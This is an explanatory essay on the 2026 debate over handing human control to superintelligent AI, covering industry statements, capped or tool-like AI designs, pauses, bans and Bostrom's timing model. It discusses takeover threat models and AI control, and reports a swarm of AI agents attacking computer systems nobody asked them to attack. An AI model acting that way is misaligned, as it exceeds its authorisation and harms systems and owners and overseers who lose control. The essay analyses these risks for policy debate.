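The estimate has also changed meaning as it has spread. In Parekh's account, Teslo's range of views includes people who welcome a benevolent superintelligence and people who are merely resigned to one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the same figure as the share that "supports handover", but people who are resigned to handover don't necessarily support it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Williams also argues that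 effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has become too open to handover, and he criticises its closeness to AI companies.

### Does everyone merely think it is inevitable?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the apparent support for machine rule comes from the belief that it is inevitable. He calls this "the silent consensus", which is also the name of his essay about it. In a lecture at Harvard in October, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry do not agree that machine rule would be good. He said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

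Ball opposes the view that AI will surpass human intelligence and therefore run companies and governments better than people do, so people will give way to it. He told his audience that he despised this consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities. He also thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of how institutions should work alongside AI.

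As evidence against inevitability, Ball argued that a believer who had heard today's AI systems described five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there now is. This is fair evidence against the view that influence shifts in step with capability, but weaker evidence about what comes later. In Growiec's model of automation, human work can keep its value until machines take over the last essential step, and then lose it quickly. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he said, people may have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles.

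Ball has also supplied a good argument against the milder forms of handover, perhaps without intending to. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the August post that launched his team's blog, opens with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough against the encroaching spirit of power. Madison's answer was to divide power among people who could resist one another. A charter that bars an AI guardian from everyday politics is a parchment barrier unless someone can enforce it. The members of a Parliament of Angels would not check one another much if they were all copies of one model, even though such a parliament might seem closer to Madison's solution.

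### What is the alternative?

Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but he thinks most of its other opponents have avoided the hard part. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that very strong forces will push towards a handover and that, once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He argues that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He suspects that company leaders know the public does not want a handover, have no better plan, and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AI.

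He has a strong case that the alternatives are unstable. If people keep command of a superintelligence, particular people will hold it, with all the dangers of a coup. If many people each command one, those who delegate more will tend to outcompete those who stop to think. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon made a related point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Roon wrote that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organisations keep converging on bringing about the machine future faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

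A handover can look attractive because the alternative is poor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good future under a trusted AI scores 100, a good future in which people direct a superintelligence scores 80, and a failure of either plan scores zero. If people have a 90 percent chance of directing it well, their plan has an expected score of 72, and a handover is better only if the AI is more than 72 percent likely to be trustworthy. If their chance is 50 percent, their plan has an expected score of 40, and a handover is better even if the AI is only 45 percent likely to be trustworthy.

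A future without superintelligence that scores only 60 but has a 95 percent chance of going well has an expected score of 57, which beats both plans in the second case. Mowshowitz similarly argues that handover can be the least bad choice once people have built a superintelligence they can't safely direct, and that this is a reason not to build one. He concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence while nobody has a good plan even for an aligned one.

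A supporter of human control can reply that no political arrangement has ever been perfectly stable. Democracies need constant repair, and people tried them without waiting for a permanent solution. This reply works as long as people can try again after a failure. Mowshowitz would say that they probably could not try again after a failure involving superintelligence.

### The quarrel among AI companies

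These questions became a public dispute in November 2026. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They said some employees have come to agree that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases this would be the right choice if it could be done safely. A company spokesperson told Mills that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often advocated human control, and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

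Mills also collected remarks by Amodei that sounded more favorable to handing over control. In February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans. In an essay that year, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

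Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. He thought Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report.

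The distinction between performing a task and governing is sound, and some of the quotations describe only tasks. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute, but a government can order every such car off the road. Designing a drug is also a task, whereas deciding which patients get it when supplies are short is closer to governing. The boundary gets harder to find as AI systems take on more tasks. If they write a ministry's forecasts, draft its rules and assess the results, the minister may govern very little despite signing everything.

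The passage about distributing resources is harder to explain as a task, since dividing up an economy is among the most political things a government does. But Amodei offered it as one possible future and said the AI systems' judgments might derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks in his reply.

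Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. He argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from other Anthropic leaders' much more explicit statements. Parekh, for instance, lists the company's co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. Mowshowitz looked for contrary evidence and concluded that the denial matched what Amodei has consistently said in public. The closest he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, and he doubted that it had full corporate approval. The colleagues' statements are evidence about Anthropic's culture, but they don't show that Amodei is lying, and someone can expect a handoff and still dislike the idea. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

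Leaders at other AI companies took the opportunity to sound firmer. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said early in the month that people should always be in control of the future. He later called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for using such phrases without much changing what they were building. He has a point, but his own company, like every other in this market, also has commercial reasons to reassure a worried public. Some AI leaders told Mills they feared that talk of handover was feeding a backlash.

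OpenAI then made Altman's view a company position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that AI should maximise human empowerment. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, picks out two principles from the statement. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

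Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His complaint fits the first principle better, because an evolving limit can always be raised, but it is too harsh on the second, which would mean something if an outsider judged the safeguards. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity might show that a model has become more capable, but it can't show whether people can still overrule it.

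### Handing over the laboratory first

A company could hand control of its research to AI long before any country voted on doing the same with its government. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has warned about this kind of handoff. According to Mowshowitz, it wants governments to quickly get a much clearer view of what is happening, through reports on how much companies have automated the relevant development loops. The most important loop is the one in which AI systems help design and train their successors.

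A single number would not be enough to show how much control people keep. The Straits Times reports that by September Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Writing code is a task in Amodei's sense, and people could still be choosing every goal and rejecting half the results, or they could be approving whatever Claude writes. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision of this work, because AI that builds its successors too autonomously could advance faster than people can control or adapt to.

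Staff could bring about a handover without believing in it. Teslo has said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. A useful report to a government would therefore include how often people had recently overruled the AI systems on what to build next, how long they took to decide, and whether the work could have continued without those systems.

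## Can AI transform the world while people stay in charge?

People who oppose handing control to AI usually still want the medicine and science that a superintelligence might bring. Some hope to get them from AI systems that are very capable but never take charge. Others would make people more capable, or delay superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it.

### Systems limited by design

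Eric Drexler, whose plans for confining superhuman devices Vinge had attacked in 1993, returned to the problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that superintelligent abilities could come from a large collection of services, rather than a single mind with plans of its own. Each service would do one bounded task on a fixed budget and then stop. In the drug-research programme, separate services would choose proteins to target, design molecules and plan trials, and the staff would decide what to order next. AI could also speed up the building of new services. This would be an intelligence explosion in Good's and Chalmers's sense, spread across a whole research industry and still directed by people.

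But customers may not want to keep placing orders for separate AI services. A company that joins the services into one agent with a long-term goal saves the time its staff spent passing work between them, and its competitors may have to do the same. Drexler could reply that much of what agents do today still fits his model. For example, when Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique, it gave them one task and a fixed amount of computing time. But the tasks stay short only because operators choose to keep them that way.

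The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI systems that answer questions but don't take actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability, and the other uses the theories to answer questions. A chemist could use the system to estimate how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, but the system would have no goal that depended on what she did next. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

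A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. The threshold would have to be extremely low. If an agent took ten million actions a year, each with a risk just below one in a million, people should expect about ten of them to cause serious harm.

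People can easily turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. They can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat. The design therefore protects people from a system's own goals but not from users who want an agent. If people ran the experiments themselves, a Scientist AI could still make science much faster, and it could contribute to an intelligence explosion if they asked it how to build better AI.

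In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced a team to build "Humanist Superintelligence". He wants systems that work on particular problems, such as a medical system that diagnoses better than any doctor, with limits on how far they can act alone. Most writers would not use the word "superintelligence" for a system that excelled only at medicine. Such a system could advance medicine faster than doctors can follow, without setting off an intelligence explosion. But Microsoft chose the limits and can lift them, and medicine is hard to separate from other subjects. A system told to reduce deaths from heart disease would soon have reasons to study food prices, advertising and politics.

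In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would avoid AI systems that combine three properties at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He draws the line there because people's usefulness depends on the same combination, so such systems could replace them entirely. A program that beats everyone at Go lacks generality, and a chatbot that waits for the next question lacks autonomy. Aguirre calls systems without the full combination "Tool AI" and expects them to transform medicine, science and education.

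Autonomy is probably the easiest of the three properties to add, for the same reason that a Scientist AI is easy to misuse. Aguirre therefore relies on law and hardware. Governments would measure and cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems, partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems would be protected from that liability. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these rules because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

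Governments would need to tighten the caps regularly. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a fixed cap would allow abilities that had once needed a thousand times as much. Governments have not adopted such caps. If they did, many fields could still advance quickly, but an intelligence explosion would soon run out of permitted computing power. Aguirre would let humanity as a whole decide whether to build more independent systems, once people knew how to build and govern them safely.

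### Enhanced people

Vinge's intelligence amplification would make people part of the superhuman mind. In 1993 he suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can rarely improve their play.

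The same could happen inside a merged mind. Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the brain to connect people to computers, and the non-biological part of their thinking to become far more powerful than the biological part. Suppose the machine part makes a million decisions a second and the brain needs half a second to review one. The brain can then review one decision in 500,000. If the machine part waits for the brain, the merged person loses most of the extra speed, just as a company does when people review every step. Otherwise, the brain no longer checks most of the person's decisions.

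Kurzweil could answer that people never review most of their own thinking. A fielder's visual system works out where a ball will land without her noticing, and we don't say it controls her. This reply is fair if the machine part does similar jobs, but weaker if it also makes her plans and supplies the arguments that persuade her to follow them. One test is whether she could switch it off for a week and still judge for herself whether she wanted it back. And if a company can update the machine part overnight, the company may have more control over her plans than she does.

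A person who merged with AI could control herself perfectly and still be beyond anyone else's control. People without the technology might find her as hard to correct as a superintelligent machine, which is why one of Vinge's reviewers worried about a sinister elite. If enhanced people designed better enhancements, they could set off an explosion of intelligence and create a future that unenhanced people could not foresee. Whether that future was beyond human control would depend partly on whether the enhanced people still counted as human.

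Technology for enhancing human intelligence is much less advanced than AI. Brain implants have let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but they have not made healthy people superhumanly intelligent.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also favors closer links between brains and computers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he suggested that people would have less reason to leave planning to machines if they could exchange ideas with them in milliseconds. His broader proposal in the essay is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. No person or machine could then easily overpower the rest, so people would stay in charge without needing a central authority to protect them.

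Defensive acceleration is difficult because defenders must protect everything, while an attacker may need only one gap. If a country relied on 1,000 systems, and each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them survived would be only 37 percent. Defence against a superintelligence might also require another superintelligence, which people would have to control. In 2025 Buterin added an emergency measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Defensive acceleration would allow ever faster change, but people could survive an intelligence explosion this way only if their defences improved as quickly as the threats.

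### Buying time

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky it is, and the ability to hold back its development. Delay provides only the last of these, so it helps most if people use the time to improve the other two.

Goertzel described his temporary guardian, the AI Nanny, in a 2012 paper. It would be only slightly more intelligent than people but would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than to people. People would therefore lose control to the Nanny unless they could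 dismiss it, and they would not regain control when its rule ended.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. A draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes the call. The statement's conditions are sensible but vague, since someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many make a consensus.

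In November 2025 a team at MIRI published a detailed design for an international ban on large AI training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI systems. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit. The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let a hidden cluster do more. Monitoring so many of the world's chips would also give the system's operators power they could abuse.

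In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses the term more broadly than most writers do, to include any system that can match human performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would therefore ban human-level AI too, and lawyers could argue about whether it covers some systems already in use.

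The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison, and that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill.

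President Trump chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

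Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

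Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies and have nearly the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

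In November, he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation. One is to limit how fast AI can build its own successors. After a company developed a significantly better model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

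Even if AI could do everything else instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. If each generation doubled capability, lengthening the wait from 14 to 90 days would cut the maximum yearly gain from about 67 million times to 16 times. In practice, the rest of each generation also takes substantial time, so the effect would be smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. He expects that postponing pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

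Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an international agreement. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85.

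These proposals would leave room for different kinds of singularity:

| Proposal | What kind of singularity could follow? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | An intelligence explosion under a later AI, after up to 200 years | A proposal on paper |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Any kind that people could control, once both conditions were met | A petition with no legal force |
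| MIRI's prohibition | Faster change from existing AI; no explosion until the ban ended | A draft that needs governments' support |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Faster change from more limited AI; no explosion under the ban | Introduced, with long odds in Congress |
| Amodei's pacing | An intelligence explosion, but with a delay between generations | Anthropic is trying a short wait; the law is only a proposal |

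### What would stop someone from removing the limits?

One developer could undermine any of these arrangements by breaking the rules to get ahead. Ordinary penalties can prevent some of this cheating. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion by cheating but would pay a $300 billion fine if regulators caught it before it profited. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of being caught were more than 25 percent.

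A fine might not deter a developer that expected to control a superintelligence, because the fine might be impossible to collect afterwards, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. If they had a 30 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have an 88 percent chance of stopping a six-month project but only a 30 percent chance of stopping a one-month project. A prohibition may therefore need to restrict research as well as chips.

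An agreement would need less policing if the parties feared the technology. Suppose a government values success with superintelligence at 100, safe restraint at 60 and catastrophe at zero. If its rivals are holding back, it should race only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 40 percent. A government that puts the risk at 50 percent has no reason to cheat, but one that puts it at 5 percent does. The capable government or company that sees the least risk is therefore the most likely to break the agreement.

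The philosopher Toby Ord is fairly hopeful. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July, he said that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But the essay argues that one country slowing down alone would not work, so it examines ways for each country to check on the other.

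Scott Alexander also opposes stopping alone, although he would prefer a global pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that if a global pause proves impossible, careful companies should stay ahead and then use their lead to do alignment research just before they build superintelligence, when the available models would help most. He uses "SURA" to mean stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, with no plan for what to do if others keep going. A careful company that stopped this way would lose the lead it might later need.

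Geoffrey Irving, who has given a high estimate of extinction risk, thinks this argument defeats only a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't pause too. The company could choose a definition of "pause" that suited its own teams instead of waiting for everyone to agree on one. If it tried this for three months without success, it would lose at most about three months of capability research and gain some alignment research.

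The offer to resume also creates a problem, because competitors who expect the company to restart can wait. The company would have to decide whether those competitors were undecided or stalling. Irving acknowledges that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. Amodei goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he also writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. A three-month pause could therefore cost one company its lead over American rivals without giving China the lead.

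Lifland would use a pause to begin negotiations. He wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects to racing for a safety lead. He argues that Alexander's fallback plan is in practice the same as openly nationalist racing, because both sides conclude that they are the good people and must get there first. Any rival can reason the same way just as sincerely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by staying in front to set a good example. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from behind, but he thinks the effect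 is weaker.

Irving's proposal would produce useful evidence about whether others would follow. Anthropic's six-week delay can't provide much, because the company is still improving its models in other ways and did not make the delay depend on what its rivals did.

### What does waiting cost?

A successful pause could still cost many lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

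(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years, because a long wait is unnecessary if the research is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. He expects especially rapid progress once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Alexander's fallback plan has similar timing and the same weakness, which is that a company in a race may be unable to pause at the end.

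The limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. Some versions of Bostrom's model count each year of life 3 percent less for every year of delay. With a constant yearly risk of death *m*, a person's remaining life is then worth 1/(m + 0.03) of today's years. Using Bostrom's life expectancies, that is about 18.2 years without superintelligence and 32.6 with it. This modest change in one assumption lowers the acceptable risk in the simple model from 97 to about 44 percent, which is still very high.

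The simple model also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous. A defender could say that the second is less fair because some people gain from others' deaths, whereas the first exposes everyone to the same risk. But the model leaves out fairness, and if fairness matters, life expectancy alone can't determine which risks are acceptable.

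In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In the preface to the online version, he says he set aside the effect on future generations, which can justify a far longer delay, and that other important factors would also have to be considered.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people alive today care about more than their own lifespans, and may want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting longer, but added that concern for parents favours moving sooner.

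His model also implies that older and sicker people should generally want superintelligence earlier than young and healthy people, because they have less time to wait. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls support for rushing abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Someone who expects to live another 25 years can reasonably refuse a large risk of dying in the next seven, even for a chance at centuries of life.

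A pause might also last much longer than anyone intended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on investment, which a pause would drive away and which would be hard to bring back. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long stop is low because people would not forget such a valuable technology, and compares refusing to stop over this risk to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again.

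Pauses can last for decades. Italy closed its last nuclear power stations in 1990 and was still debating whether to build new ones 35 years later. A similar delay to superintelligence could deprive many people now alive of their only chance of a much longer life. But people who had paused AI development could still change their minds, as Italians could about nuclear power.
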